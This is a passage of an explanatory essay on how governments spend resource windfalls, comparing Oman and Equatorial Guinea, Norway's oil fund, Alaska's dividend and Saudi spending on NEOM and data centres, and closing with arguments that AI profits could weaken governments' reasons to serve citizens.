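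It is unclear how far these results apply to national governments. Many of the Brazilian and Colombian towns had weak or middling institutions, and a president usually faces more journalists and a stronger legislature than a small-town mayor does. But federal auditors and police can investigate a mayor, while a president may control the people who would investigate him. Elected national governments could therefore spend windfalls better or worse than these towns did.

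None of these studies compares a democracy with an autocracy. Every town in the Brazilian data elected its mayor, so the data cannot show whether unelected governors would have spent the oil money better or worse. Suppose elected mayors turned only 30 of every 100 reais into useful services. If unelected governors in the same towns would have managed 10, elections tripled the benefit to residents, but if they would have managed 50, elections reduced it.

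## Why Oman built a welfare state and Equatorial Guinea did not

*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares two oil-rich autocracies that used their money in opposite ways. From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly over $8,000 a year per person in natural resource rents. Both had been desperately poor in the 1970s. Sultan Qaboos bin Said ruled Oman from 1970 until his death in 2020, and President Teodoro Obiang has ruled Equatorial Guinea since 1979.

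In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle Eastern average was 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109 over the same period and remained above the sub-Saharan average of 89. Child mortality normally means deaths before the age of five and infant mortality means deaths in the first year, so the two countries' figures may not be comparable. If Equatorial Guinea's figures cover only infants, the gap between the countries is wider than it looks.

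Comparing the two countries by their rents also makes them look more alike than they are. Oman found oil in the mid-1960s, but Equatorial Guinea found it only in 1991, so Equatorial Guinea had no oil money for half of those four decades. Obiang's uncle ruled for the first eight years, and his bloody dictatorship drove about a third of the population abroad. Still, two decades of oil revenue gave Equatorial Guinea plenty of time to build clinics, given that Oman more than doubled its number of clinics in three years.

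### Oman before and after the 1970 coup

Qaboos's father, Sultan Said bin Taimur, was obsessed with staying out of debt and kept delaying the few schools and clinics he had begun. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people," he told British diplomats, whose confidential reports are Eibl and Hertog's main source. He allocated 75 per cent of his 1968 budget to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education.

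A revolt had begun in 1965 in Dhofar, in the south. The rebels' main complaint was that Oman remained undeveloped while its oil revenue increased and its neighbours grew richer. In 1968 their movement became openly Marxist and set out to overthrow the governments of Oman and the nearby sheikhdoms. A second group formed the next year to organise discontented young people across the country. By December 1969 the British consul general doubted that Said could survive beyond 1971. The second group then attacked the armed forces outside Dhofar, and in July 1970 Qaboos deposed his father with British support.

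Within days, Qaboos ordered new schools, health facilities and water supplies. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year. By 1973 Oman had gone from 3 schools to 68, and from 13 clinics to 29. Government spending more than doubled to 46 million rials in 1971 and rose another 70 per cent in 1972. Over 40 per cent of the 1972 total went to development projects such as roads, schools and hospitals.

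After world oil prices soared, Qaboos could pay for this without cutting the army. In 1975 he spent more than 500 million rials. About 225 million of that, or 45 per cent, went to defence and security, which was nearly three times the government's entire spending in 1973. That left about 275 million for everything else. His forces defeated the Dhofar rebels by 1976. British diplomats thought that the new civilian services had helped to win Dhofaris back, though Qaboos also treated rebels who changed sides generously and had military help from Iran.

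Oil revenue alone did not create Oman's welfare state, because Said had it and refused to share it. The role of the revolt is harder to establish, since Said faced the same rebels and still refused. Eibl and Hertog argue that the revolt led to the welfare state by getting Said removed. The archives support this, because both Qaboos and the British said in private that Oman needed development to prevent a revolution. But Qaboos might have built schools even without a revolt, since new leaders tend to provide more public goods than long-serving ones.

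### Where Equatorial Guinea's money went

Obiang once called his country's oil "manna from heaven" and repeatedly promised to put health and education first. But Human Rights Watch's *Manna From Heaven* (2017) uses IMF figures to show that in 2011 the government spent 82 per cent of its budget on infrastructure, 3 per cent on education and less than 2 per cent on health. Forty-five other countries with similar incomes per person spent at least four times as much on health and education.

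Equatorial Guinea's results were poor even by regional standards. In 2012, 42 per cent of children of primary age were out of school. Two modern hospitals opened, but they charged fees that ordinary people could not afford. Maternal mortality was an exception. It fell from 1,050 deaths per 100,000 births in 1995 to 342 in 2015. Some of the infrastructure is useful, including more than 2,000 kilometres of roads.

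Court cases and leaked documents show how some of the money reached the ruling family. In 2004 a United States Senate investigation found that oil companies had paid Equatorial Guinea's revenue into an account at Riggs Bank in Washington. The president could withdraw it if a son or nephew also signed. More than $35 million went to a senior official's personal accounts, an offshore company owned by the wife of the bank's account manager, and two companies unknown to the bank.

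Obiang's eldest son and heir, Teodoro Nguema Obiang Mangue, known as Teodorin, is now vice president. American prosecutors alleged that he had corruptly amassed over $300 million on an official salary of less than $100,000 a year. In 2014 he agreed to forfeit assets worth more than $30 million. Saadoun notes that a French court later convicted him in his absence of laundering over $120 million. He has said his money came from legitimate businesses.

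Building contracts may have been another route. *As Equatorial Guinea burned through oil riches, millions were funneled* (2025), by the international journalists' group ICIJ, uses leaked records of the Portuguese construction firm Zagope. The government awarded Zagope nearly $1.2 billion in contracts between 2009 and 2012. From 2014 to 2018 Zagope paid more than $86 million to Somagui, a forestry company belonging to Teodorin. One agreement gave Somagui 32 per cent of the value of a road contract, payable only after the state had paid Zagope. It is unclear whether Somagui did any of the work. Portugal's attorney general has opened an inquiry, according to ICIJ's *Portugal launches probe into construction giant’s dealings with Equatorial Guinea’s vice president* (2025).

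If those payments were bribes, the 82 per cent of the budget spent on infrastructure in 2011 may include a large amount of private goods. The agency that awards most public contracts answers to the president's office, according to EG Justice's *EG and the CPLP*, so the officials best placed to detect inflated prices depend on the family that may profit from them.

The most ambitious project is a new capital in the rainforest, Ciudad de la Paz, near Obiang's home town. The official reason for moving has some merit, because the old capital, Malabo, is on an island and most of the country's activity is on the mainland. But the plan was for a city of 200,000 people in a country with fewer than two million. ICIJ reports that the project took up half of the government's budget in 2016. Human Rights Watch attributes the estimate to the IMF, but describes it once as half the budget and once as half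 of public investment, which would be less.

Construction stopped when oil revenue fell, and a reporter who visited for ICIJ's *Power is exercised arbitrarily* (2025) found empty boulevards and abandoned building sites. Obiang nevertheless made the city the official capital by decree in January 2026 and gave public services a year to move, according to MyJoyOnline. The cabinet first met there in July. In September, Radio Macuto's *Ciudad de la Paz, capital de papel y funcionarios en Bata* (2026) reported that ruling-party employees were still living in Bata, the largest mainland city, because the capital lacked housing and services. By November Teodorin was supervising new construction, according to the Government of Equatorial Guinea's *S.E. Nguema Obiang Mangue supervisa el avance de las obras* (2026). The government has returned to the project while oil output is falling, a decline also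 reported in Diarra's *Equatorial Guinea Explained 2026* (2026).

### When a ruler gains by paying for welfare

Eibl and Hertog share the pessimistic assumption of most formal models that rulers with oil money would rather keep it. They argue that a ruler has reason to spend it on welfare when an organised mass movement threatens to take over the central government and he thinks better living standards would reduce the movement's support. Relying on repression alone is risky because soldiers may defect and violence may spread.

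An invented example shows why oil matters. Suppose a ruler receives $10 billion a year and faces a 30 per cent chance of overthrow. Spending $2 billion on clinics and schools would reduce that chance to 5 per cent. Without the spending, he would keep an average of $7 billion, which is 70 per cent of $10 billion. With it, he would keep an average of $7.6 billion, which is 95 per cent of the remaining $8 billion, so he builds the clinics and schools. If the initial risk were below 24 per cent, he would do better to keep the money. A ruler with only $2.5 billion would lose by spending $2 billion, even at a 30 per cent risk. On this theory, anything that removed the threat of revolt, as some writers expect AI to do, would also remove the motive for welfare.

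Separatists want to govern their own region, so a national health service does little to satisfy them, and governments usually fight them or punish them by withdrawing services. A ruler can pay a rival general or prince directly rather than through public services. Brief riots are also unlikely to produce lasting programmes, since the organisers may be gone in a month.

Equatorial Guinea fits this account reasonably well. Its armed challengers have included separatists on the island of Bioko in 1998 and foreign mercenaries in 2004, but no mass movement has come close to taking power. The human rights lawyer Tutu Alicante told ICIJ that the regime either jails its opponents or buys them off. However, the opposition is weak partly because of repression and exile. The theory explains what a ruler does once a mass movement has formed, but not why one formed under Said and not under Obiang.

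A ruler who shares oil money may need to share a lot of it to avoid conflict. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) found that transferring large shares of oil wealth can prevent conflict, whereas transferring small shares can trigger it. This could help explain why some regimes build extensive welfare states and others barely try.

### The global test

To see whether Oman was typical, Eibl and Hertog used V-Dem's ratings of anti-system movements, which run from 0 to 4. They counted a country as threatened once its score reached 3, which indicates a substantial threat to the regime. They classed leftist, rightist and religious movements as seeking control of the central government, and movements for independence or autonomy as separatist. They counted a country as oil-rich if it had consistently received at least $500 per person in oil rents.

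The main method, generalised synthetic control, estimates what would have happened to each threatened country without the threat. It identifies hidden trends that the unthreatened countries share, such as a worldwide spread of schooling. It measures how closely the threatened country followed each trend before the threat began, and uses this to project the country's path afterwards. The estimated effect is the gap between the country's actual path and its projected one. Each country needed at least ten years of data from before the threat, and the results cover the 15 years after it began.

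The table gives the average effects. The equality scores measure access to good basic health care and schooling on a scale from 0 to 4, and enrolment is in percentage points. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5 per cent level.

| Outcome | Centre-seeking threat, oil-rich | Centre-seeking threat, oil-poor | Separatist threat, oil-rich | Separatist threat, oil-poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
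| Health equality | +0.25* | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| Education equality | +0.22* | −0.09 | +0.36* | −0.12* |
| Primary enrolment | +9.7* | −5.9* | −8.9* | +11.5* |
| Secondary enrolment | +15.0* | −0.5 | +0.4 | −5.5* |
| Threatened countries | 7–16 | 8–16 | 3–5 | 4–7 |

Only oil-rich countries facing a centre-seeking threat improved on all four measures. The 15-point rise in secondary enrolment is the most impressive result, because secondary schools are expensive and foreign donors have seldom paid for them. But that result is based on nine threatened countries, and the separatist results are based on even fewer. In oil-rich countries, education equality also rose more under separatist threats than under centre-seeking ones, which the theory does not predict.

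Primary enrolment is the least reliable measure. Many countries, including poor ones, had already enrolled nearly every child, so they had little room to improve. It also covered the fewest countries and did worst in tests of whether the real and projected paths matched before the threat.

A second method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in threatened countries with the change in others over the same years. It also lets the effect vary with the amount of oil money instead of dividing countries into rich and poor. For a centre-seeking threat, the estimated effect on secondary enrolment, in percentage points, is

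−2.97 + 1.22 × ln(oil rents per person).

At $8,000 per person this comes to about 8 points, roughly half the estimate from the first method. Health and education equality again improved more where rents were higher, but primary enrolment showed no clear pattern. The equivalent formula for separatist threats gives nearly 9 points at $8,000, and Eibl and Hertog acknowledge that this result may be an exception to their theory. The evidence that oil and a centre-seeking threat together lead to better services is therefore stronger than the evidence that separatist threats don't have this effect.

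### Britain, imitation and the coding of threats

Britain helped install Qaboos and supplied his senior advisers, so British influence may explain Oman's welfare state as much as the rebel threat does. Eibl and Hertog reply that Qaboos repeatedly asked for development projects himself, even after Oman ended its protectorate treaty with Britain in 1971. Diplomats had complained freely about his father's refusal to build schools, and they would probably have complained about Qaboos too if he had resisted spending. More persuasively, Eibl and Hertog's global results held when they considered only regimes that did not rely on foreign support.

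Gulf rulers may also have copied one another. Arab nationalism threatened all the region's oil monarchies, and each could see what its neighbours were doing. But Eibl and Hertog's main results held when they left out the Middle East and North Africa, and when they kept only the first country in each region to face a given type of threat. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be limited to the Gulf, although these tests leave even fewer countries to study.

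The coding of threats is a more serious weakness, because V-Dem's experts often judge movements decades later, when they know how the government responded. If a ruler built hundreds of schools to defeat a movement, an expert may infer from the schools that the movement was dangerous. Bad services can also cause revolts, so threatened countries may start with worse services and have more room to catch up. Eibl and Hertog argue that poor services would bias their results against finding an improvement, because a government would first have to reverse a decline. Matching earlier trends reduces this problem but cannot rule out a catch-up that would have begun without a threat.

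The results hold for leftist movements, but not for the mixed group of religious and far-right ones. Eibl and Hertog suggest this is because only leftists clearly demand redistribution, though there were too few other movements to be sure. If they are right, a ruler who fears an Islamist takeover may have much less reason to build clinics than one who fears Marxists.

Gulf welfare systems exclude foreign workers, which also affects the measurements. Foreigners make up more than two-fifths of Oman's population, but V-Dem's health measure is based on how many *citizens* lack good care, so a country could score well while denying care to migrants. The theory can account for their exclusion, because a government can deport foreign workers who organise and has little need to buy their loyalty.

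### What coalition size leaves unexplained

Equatorial Guinea looks much as selectorate theory predicts for a small winning coalition. A family controls the revenue, insiders receive contracts, and the public gets little. But Qaboos also depended on a small coalition, so coalition size cannot explain why he behaved so differently.

The size of the selectorate might explain some of the difference, but far too little to account for Oman's welfare state. Obiang holds elections in which almost any citizen could in principle become a supporter, and his party officially won 94.9 per cent of the vote in 2022. A hereditary sultan's possible successors come from one family. Obiang's larger selectorate should let him keep more money for himself, but in the earlier worked example, a much smaller selectorate raised spending on public goods by less than two per cent of the budget.

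The version of the theory that includes revolt comes closer to fitting the evidence. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect a threatened ruler with free resources to restrict coordination goods, which help people organise, such as a free press. Sultan Said also restricted schooling, treating it as a coordination good. Qaboos expanded schooling but kept political parties illegal. Eibl and Hertog found that repression increased after every type of threat, in countries with and without oil. Their findings contradict the prediction that oil-rich rulers will respond to a revolt by neglecting the public, but not the narrower prediction that they will stop people organising.

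Later work on selectorate theory also gives more weight to who is threatening the ruler. Smith (2023) found that governments became more or less accountable depending on whether the masses or the elite posed the greater threat. The study covers political institutions, not budgets, but it also suggests that a ruler's response depends on people outside the coalition as well as on the coalition's size.

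Oman's leftist movements had almost disappeared by the late 1970s, yet the government kept paying for generous services. Eibl and Hertog think welfare programmes last because cutting them would give opponents a new cause. If they are right, a revolt can affect a country's budget for decades after the rebels have lost.

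## How Norway, Alaska and Saudi Arabia have used oil money

Elected governments have also used oil money in very different ways. Norway puts its oil revenue into a foreign investment fund and spends part of the returns on public services. Alaska pays some of its oil wealth to residents in cash. Saudi Arabia, where the king appoints the government, has spent heavily on public jobs and subsidies. Over the past decade, it has also spent heavily on giant building projects and then data centres.

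### Norway's fund and the spending rule

Norway's oil fund, the Government Pension Fund Global, held 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). It is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, worth about $440,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people at that autumn's exchange rate.

By law, all of Norway's net cash flow from oil and gas goes into the fund, and only parliament can take money out. Under a 2001 guideline, withdrawals should, over time, match the fund's expected return after inflation, so that the capital lasts for later generations. The government first estimated that return at 4 per cent and lowered its estimate to 3 per cent in 2017, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework*. For a fund of 20,000 billion kroner, the change lowers the yearly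 allowance from 800 billion to 600 billion. The fund also invests only abroad, so politicians cannot use it to buy failing businesses in their own districts.

Governments may exceed the limit in a recession and should stay below it in good years. For 2026 the government proposed using 579.4 billion kroner, or 2.8 per cent of the fund, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026*. That would cover 26.8 per cent of government spending. For 2027 it asked for 608.4 billion, or 2.7 per cent (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år*, 2026).

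Norway therefore saves less than one might expect from the law. In the 2026 budget, 521 billion kroner of oil and gas cash was projected to go into the fund and 452 billion to come out, leaving 69 billion of new saving. The 579.4 billion figure is higher than the 452 billion withdrawal because it excludes temporary effects, such as a one-off rise in tax receipts. Most of the fund's recent growth has come from its investments.

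Norway's Labour government has no majority, so it has to negotiate with other parties over how much oil money to spend. In June 2026 it needed four smaller parties to pass a revised budget, and the talks ran nearly two days past their deadline. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Enighet om revidert* reports that the agreement left oil spending unchanged. A deal in November then added 7.4 billion kroner to oil spending for 2027, which remains at about 2.7 per cent of the country's oil fund.

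According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026), that deal gives hospitals an extra billion kroner and offers monthly public transport passes for 499 kroner in every county. It also cuts carbon taxes for the fishing fleet by a billion kroner, makes diesel cheaper and pays 75 per cent of necessary dental costs for people over 75. Several of these are club goods, as Arena and Nicoletti would expect from a government that needs particular groups of voters.

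Spending across the whole budget is less selective. DFØ (2026), the state's financial management agency, calculates that 34 per cent goes to national insurance, which pays for pensions and benefits. Local government receives 12 per cent, regional health authorities 11 per cent and defence 8 per cent. As with Russia's oil revenue, nobody can tell which of these the oil money pays for.

Norwegians still pay a lot of tax. In the 2026 budget, the government expected to collect 1,560 billion kroner in taxes from the mainland economy, well over twice what it planned to take from the fund. Norway is therefore a very rich oil producer but not a rentier state in Beblawi's sense.

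### Did good institutions produce the fund?

The standard explanation for Norway's success is that it had good institutions before it had oil. *Mineral Rents and Social Development in Norway* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2011) points out that when companies found the Ekofisk field in the North Sea in 1969, the country already had a long democratic tradition and an effective civil service. Norway also had so many organised interests with a say in politics that no narrow group could seize the revenue. The paper adds that most voters earn less than the average income, so they gain more from public services than from tax cuts.

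Norway had also dealt with resource rents before oil. Sanders and Sandvik (2015), in *Avoiding the resource curse*, trace its resource policy to the early twentieth century, when companies wanted its waterfalls for hydropower. The laws of that period let private investors use many of them for some decades, after which the state took over the dams and power stations without payment.

But Norway had these same institutions while it was spending all its oil money. *On managing wealth* (Qvigstad, 2012), by the central bank's then deputy governor, notes that the country saved none of its oil revenue in the first 25 years. Hermod Skånland, a former governor of the bank, led a committee in 1983 that considered a fund but doubted it could work, because it thought politicians would never leave hundreds of billions abroad while people at home had unmet needs. Skånland proposed pumping the oil slowly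 instead. Parliament created the fund in 1990, but the first deposit came only in 1996, when revenue had begun to rise faster than the government was spending it.

The size of the revenue therefore mattered, and so did particular decisions. *The Norwegian Petroleum Fund as Institutionalized Self-Restraint* finds that skilful political leadership was vital to the three main decisions behind the policy. Britain also had an old parliament, a capable civil service and North Sea oil, but it built no comparable fund. This suggests that good institutions explain why nobody stole Norway's oil money better than they explain why Norway saved it. However, Britain has about twelve times as many people as Norway, so its oil brought in far less per person and saving would have been harder.

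The budget has also grown more dependent on the fund despite the rule. Oil money paid for about 10 per cent of public spending in 2011, by Qvigstad's account, compared with more than a quarter of the central government's budget now. When share prices rise, 3 per cent of the fund is a larger sum, so the government can spend more without breaking the rule. The Economic Research Forum's *Fiscal management of oil resources in booms and busts* uses Norway to argue that too loose a rule can make booms and slumps worse. In the third quarter of 2026 the fund lost 670 billion kroner, more than the withdrawal planned for 2027. A lasting fall on that scale would eventually mean higher taxes or fewer services, although the rule lets governments adjust over several years.

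### Alaska's dividend

Alaska began saving oil money because it had spent its first windfall so quickly. In 1969 the state sold drilling rights around Prudhoe Bay for $900 million, several times its annual budget, and spent the money within a few years. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. Legislators can spend the fund's earnings, but need another popular vote to spend the principal.

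Alaska's governor, Jay Hammond, proposed an annual dividend to give residents a personal reason to defend the state's oil fund from politicians. The first version paid people more the longer they had lived in Alaska. The United States Supreme Court struck it down in 1982, and the state instead sent $1,000 to every eligible resident that year, including children. Alaska had abolished its income tax two years earlier. A formula still in state law assigns roughly half of the fund's average earnings over five years to dividends.

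For decades this worked much as Hammond intended. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to balance its budget after paying dividends, and 83 per cent said no. A broad electorate preferred cash to public services, or at least did not trust its legislators to choose the services. Selectorate theory does not rule this out, since a payment to everyone also reaches people outside the winning coalition, but its usual examples are roads and clinics.

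The dividend has reduced poverty. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey, at the University of Alaska, estimated in 2016 that it kept between 15,000 and 25,000 people a year above the poverty line, in a state of about 740,000. The effect was largest among Alaska Natives in rural areas, where paid work is scarce. The estimates compare people's incomes with and without the payment, and assume that they would not have earned more without it.

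The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested whether Alaska's dividend makes people work less. They compared Alaska with a combination of other states that had followed the same employment trend before 1982. The share of people in work did not fall, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. This may be because some people cut their hours while others found jobs in shops and restaurants where residents spent their dividends. The result applies to a payment of one or two thousand dollars a year, which few people could live on.

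### Cash against services since 2016

After oil prices collapsed in 2014, Alaska could no longer pay for both its services and the full dividend without new taxes. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed half the money for dividends, which cut each payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend formula does not bind the legislature, which has to approve dividends every year like any other spending. In 2018 legislators agreed to draw about 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year to pay for both dividends and services, so a larger dividend now leaves less money for services.

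Mike Dunleavy won Alaska's 2018 election for governor after promising full dividends. In 2019 he vetoed more than $400 million of other spending, including $130 million for the state university, but restored much of it after protests and a recall campaign. The dividend reached $3,284 in 2022, when oil was expensive, and fell to $1,000 in 2025.

In 2026 nearly 600,000 Alaskans received $1,000 plus a $200 energy payment. The legislature set the amount in a bill (*Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026). The payments totaled roughly $720 million, much less than the $3.8 billion that the Permanent Fund sent to the state in its latest financial year. That transfer supplied about two-thirds of the revenue legislators can spend freely (Alaska News, *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state*, 2026). Schools were also due to receive $115 million of the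 extra revenue that high oil prices brought the state (Smith, *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus*, 2026).

The old formula would have paid about $3,900 each, according to *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (Keithley, 2026). Keithley campaigns for larger dividends and argues that the cut costs 80 per cent of Alaskan families more than the alternatives would. The arithmetic supports at least part of this, since a cut of $2,700 a person takes $10,800 from a family of four, which is 27 per cent of an income of $40,000 but less than 3 per cent of an income of $400,000. An income tax could raise the same sum with a smaller burden on poor families, and the many oil and fishery workers who live in other states would also pay it. But poor families also rely most on the schools and health care that the money from the cut pays for.

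Alaska's voters chose cash over services for many years, but the legislators they elect have since moved most of the money to services. The legislators have also protected high-income residents from an income tax, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a large electorate will always favour the poorer majority.

The fund itself may be losing some protection. It earned $8.2 billion in the year to June 2026, but for the second year in a row the state moved none of the earnings into the principal to offset inflation, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026). The earnings still belong to the fund, but a simple majority of legislators can spend them.

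### Saudi jobs, homes and subsidies

In February and March 2011, after uprisings had overthrown the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending over several years. To win over the public, he promised 500,000 homes, unemployment benefit, a minimum wage for public employees and a bonus of two months' pay. The plans also included 60,000 jobs in the interior ministry, which runs the police, and money to reward the religious authorities, regime insiders who had declared protests un-Islamic.

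The timing fits Eibl and Hertog's argument that rulers share oil money when they fear a mass movement, though imperfectly, because no strong movement had yet formed in Saudi Arabia. Abdullah seems to have responded to what had happened to other rulers.

Saudi citizens received oil money mainly through public jobs. In the mid-2010s about two-thirds of employed Saudis worked for the state, and their pay has remained the largest item in the government's budget. Almost everyone also got cheap fuel, electricity and water.

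When oil prices fell in 2014, the Gulf governments began taking some of this back. Rice University's *Mideast energy subsidy reforms succeed against the odds* reports Jim Krane's finding that at least nine Middle Eastern governments had raised energy prices, some of them after fifty years without a change. Saudi Arabia also introduced a value-added tax of 5 per cent in 2018 and tripled it in 2020. Citizens largely accepted these changes without demanding democracy, which contradicts the strict version of rentier theory, in which subsidies are a right that rulers cannot withdraw.

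Krane thinks rulers can change the form of the benefits as long as the total stays about the same. The Saudi government, for example, started paying cash to low- and middle-income households to compensate them for higher prices. Repression increased over the same period, so the lack of protest is weak evidence that people were content. The government also misjudged what people would accept when it cut public employees' allowances in September 2016. It restored them seven months later, after calls for protest had spread online.

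### NEOM and The Line

In 2016 Mohammed bin Salman, then deputy crown prince, launched Vision 2030, a plan to make the Saudi economy less dependent on oil. Its main instrument is the Public Investment Fund (PIF), which he chairs. The PIF grew from about $150 billion in 2015 to more than $900 billion by the end of 2024, partly because the state gave it shares in the national oil company, Aramco. Unlike Norway's fund, it invests mostly at home, borrows money, and can buy assets without an elected body's approval.

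The best-known project is NEOM, a new region on the Red Sea coast with an announced cost of $500 billion. Its centrepiece was to be The Line, a pair of mirrored walls 500 metres high and 170 kilometres long, with nine million people living between them. The plans included a football stadium high above the ground inside the structure (*Saudi Arabia shelves 2034 World Cup venue NEOM Stadium*, Jerusalem Post).

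By 2024 planners had cut the target for 2030 from 1.5 million residents to fewer than 300,000, and hoped to finish only 2.4 kilometres by then. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that an internal audit had put the cost of the full design at $8.8 trillion, more than 25 times the government's annual budget. The audit also found that some managers had manipulated the figures to make the project look affordable.

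The cuts continued in 2026. A report in bangkokbiznews (2026) describes cancelled contracts, a shortage of money and an internal corruption investigation. By October, work on The Line had stopped, according to *The Line wird immer kleiner* (Hochwarth, 2026). The NEOM stadium, expected to cost $2.5 billion, was on hold (*Saudi Arabia quietly shelving NEOM Stadium, one of 2034 World Cup venue*, Gulf Times, 2026). Later that month, *Saudi set to drop plans for five 2034 World Cup stadiums* (Martin, 2026) reported that the kingdom was likely to build ten venues for the tournament instead of fifteen.

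Press estimates from 2025 put spending on NEOM at $50 billion or more, though no public accounts show the total. That would average about $6 billion a year since the project was announced, or about 3 per cent of the roughly $200 billion a year that the Saudi government earns from oil. The public wage bill is much larger, at about $150 billion a year. Like Philip II's Escorial, NEOM was the most famous project but not the main expense, although The Line would have become a main expense if work had continued as planned.

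In *From Neom to wartime logistics, Saudi Arabia has learned to pivot*, Shihabi (2026) presents the retreat from NEOM as a strength because the kingdom was willing to change its original plan. Shihabi has served on NEOM's advisory board, but his argument has some merit. In Robinson and Torvik's model, politicians keep white elephants open to win votes. The crown prince didn't need NEOM to win votes, so he could drop it. For the same reason, he had been able to start it without convincing anyone that it would work.

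### From a desert city to data centres

In May 2025 the crown prince launched Humain, an AI company that the PIF owns and he chairs. It plans to run data centres with about six gigawatts of capacity by 2034, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors. The American chip designer Nvidia agreed to supply 18,000 processors for the first stage. In November 2025 the United States authorised Humain and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips.

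The Emirates have invested in both data centres and AI companies. Abu Dhabi is building a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, and OpenAI and its partners are to use the first gigawatt. Its state-backed investment company, MGX, has also bought stakes in OpenAI and xAI, which earn money if AI companies become very profitable, wherever their computers are. Norway benefits in the same way, though less, without an AI strategy, because its fund owns shares in thousands of foreign companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft.

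In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare the "sovereign AI" that technology companies now sell to governments with the concessions that gave Western companies control of Middle Eastern oil in the last century. They warn that governments could again depend on foreign firms for something they regard as their own. They also point out that oil companies had to come to the Gulf for its oil, whereas technology companies can develop AI in many countries. Saudi Arabia can offer cheap energy, land and capital, but the designers of chips and models may collect most of the economic rent.

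AI spending could diversify the economy and still be an elite project, since a ruler may enjoy the prestige of a giant data centre that also makes money. Profits alone would not show whether the data centre was a good investment, because the state can hide a subsidy in the price of electricity. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and reports a profit of $700 million a year, a return of 7 per cent. If the state supplies its power for $300 million a year less than other buyers would pay, the true return is 4 per cent. A fund that could earn 6 per cent abroad would do better to invest there, even though the data centre's reported return is higher.

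Published contracts and sales to customers who are free to buy elsewhere would be better evidence. Humain is probably a real business if foreign companies pay full price for its computing year after year, but if most of its revenue comes from ministries and other companies the PIF owns, the state is largely paying itself. The number of Saudis in skilled jobs at Humain would also matter, but data centres employ few people once they are running, so even a profitable one will do little to replace public employment.

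### Who could say no

| | Norway | Alaska | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving | All net state oil cash enters a foreign fund before parliament withdraws any | At least a quarter of mineral royalties | No fixed share, and a fund that invests mostly at home |
| Cash | No general dividend | $1,200 a person in 2026 | Payments to low- and middle-income households |
| Services and jobs | The fund covers about a quarter of the budget | The fund supplies about two-thirds of unrestricted revenue | Free health care and schooling for citizens, and a very large public payroll |
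| Construction | Ordinary public works | Ordinary public works | NEOM, stadiums and data centres |
| Who can block spending | Parliament and the parties a government needs | Legislature, governor and courts, with voters protecting the principal | The king and crown prince |

Alaska's fund holds about $124,000 per resident, compared with $440,000 in Norway's. Norway has had more oil revenue to save, and it puts that revenue into its fund first and withdraws money later, whereas Alaska has always put most of its oil revenue straight into the budget. The size of the winning coalition cannot explain the gap, because both governments are democratic.

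Giving more people a veto does not automatically increase saving. Each party in Norway's budget talks arrives with its own list of spending demands, like the rival groups in Tornell and Lane's model. The guideline helps because it gives the parties a total to argue over. It is not legally binding, and parliament could ignore it with an ordinary vote, so it lasts only while most parties expect breaking it to hurt them politically.

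In Saudi Arabia the main check on NEOM seems to have been its cost. Contractors, bankers and engineers could tell the crown prince that the plan was unrealistic, but none could stop him from starting it. In Norway, the parties bargained for weeks in 2026 before adding 7.4 billion kroner, about a third of the cost of the NEOM stadium.

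## Would AI profits be spent like oil revenue?

Gulf rulers are buying data centres partly because they hope AI will one day earn them what oil earns now. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies living on AI profits would neglect ordinary people, as badly run oil states do. They are writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at most paid work. They think AGI would be more like oil than like the steam engine or the computer, because it takes immense capital to produce, a few companies and states would control it, and it would earn money without the labour of the general population.

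### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine begin with a hypothetical AI system that costs $10,000 a year and does a junior analyst's job better than the analyst. Most companies would hire fewer graduates rather than sack everyone at once. As the systems improved, the same would happen to middle managers and eventually to senior ones, and companies that held out would lose business to those that didn't. Drago and Laine call this pyramid replacement.

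Governments would then collect most of their revenue from AI companies and the businesses that use AI, and very little from wages. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine put oil's share of government revenue at about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and would treat a shift towards figures like these as a sign that the curse had begun.

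States and companies would then stop investing in people. A government pays for schools partly because educated workers earn more and pay more tax, and a software company offers free meals because it needs engineers. Neither would get a return on that spending if machines did the work better. Parents might still prefer a human teacher, but the state would gain nothing by paying one. Drago and Laine expect AI's resource curse to be worse than oil's, because AI does not run out and because oil states still need people as soldiers and officials.

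They recognise one other reason for the powerful to care about everyone else, which is that people can vote them out or rebel. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this protection is weaker than it looks. People control a government through elections, but also implicitly, because it needs them to pay taxes and staff its offices and army. If AI slowly took over those roles, a country could keep holding elections while its leaders had less and less reason to care what voters wanted. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. People who had lost their economic power would also find it harder to defend their political power, so each loss would speed up the other.

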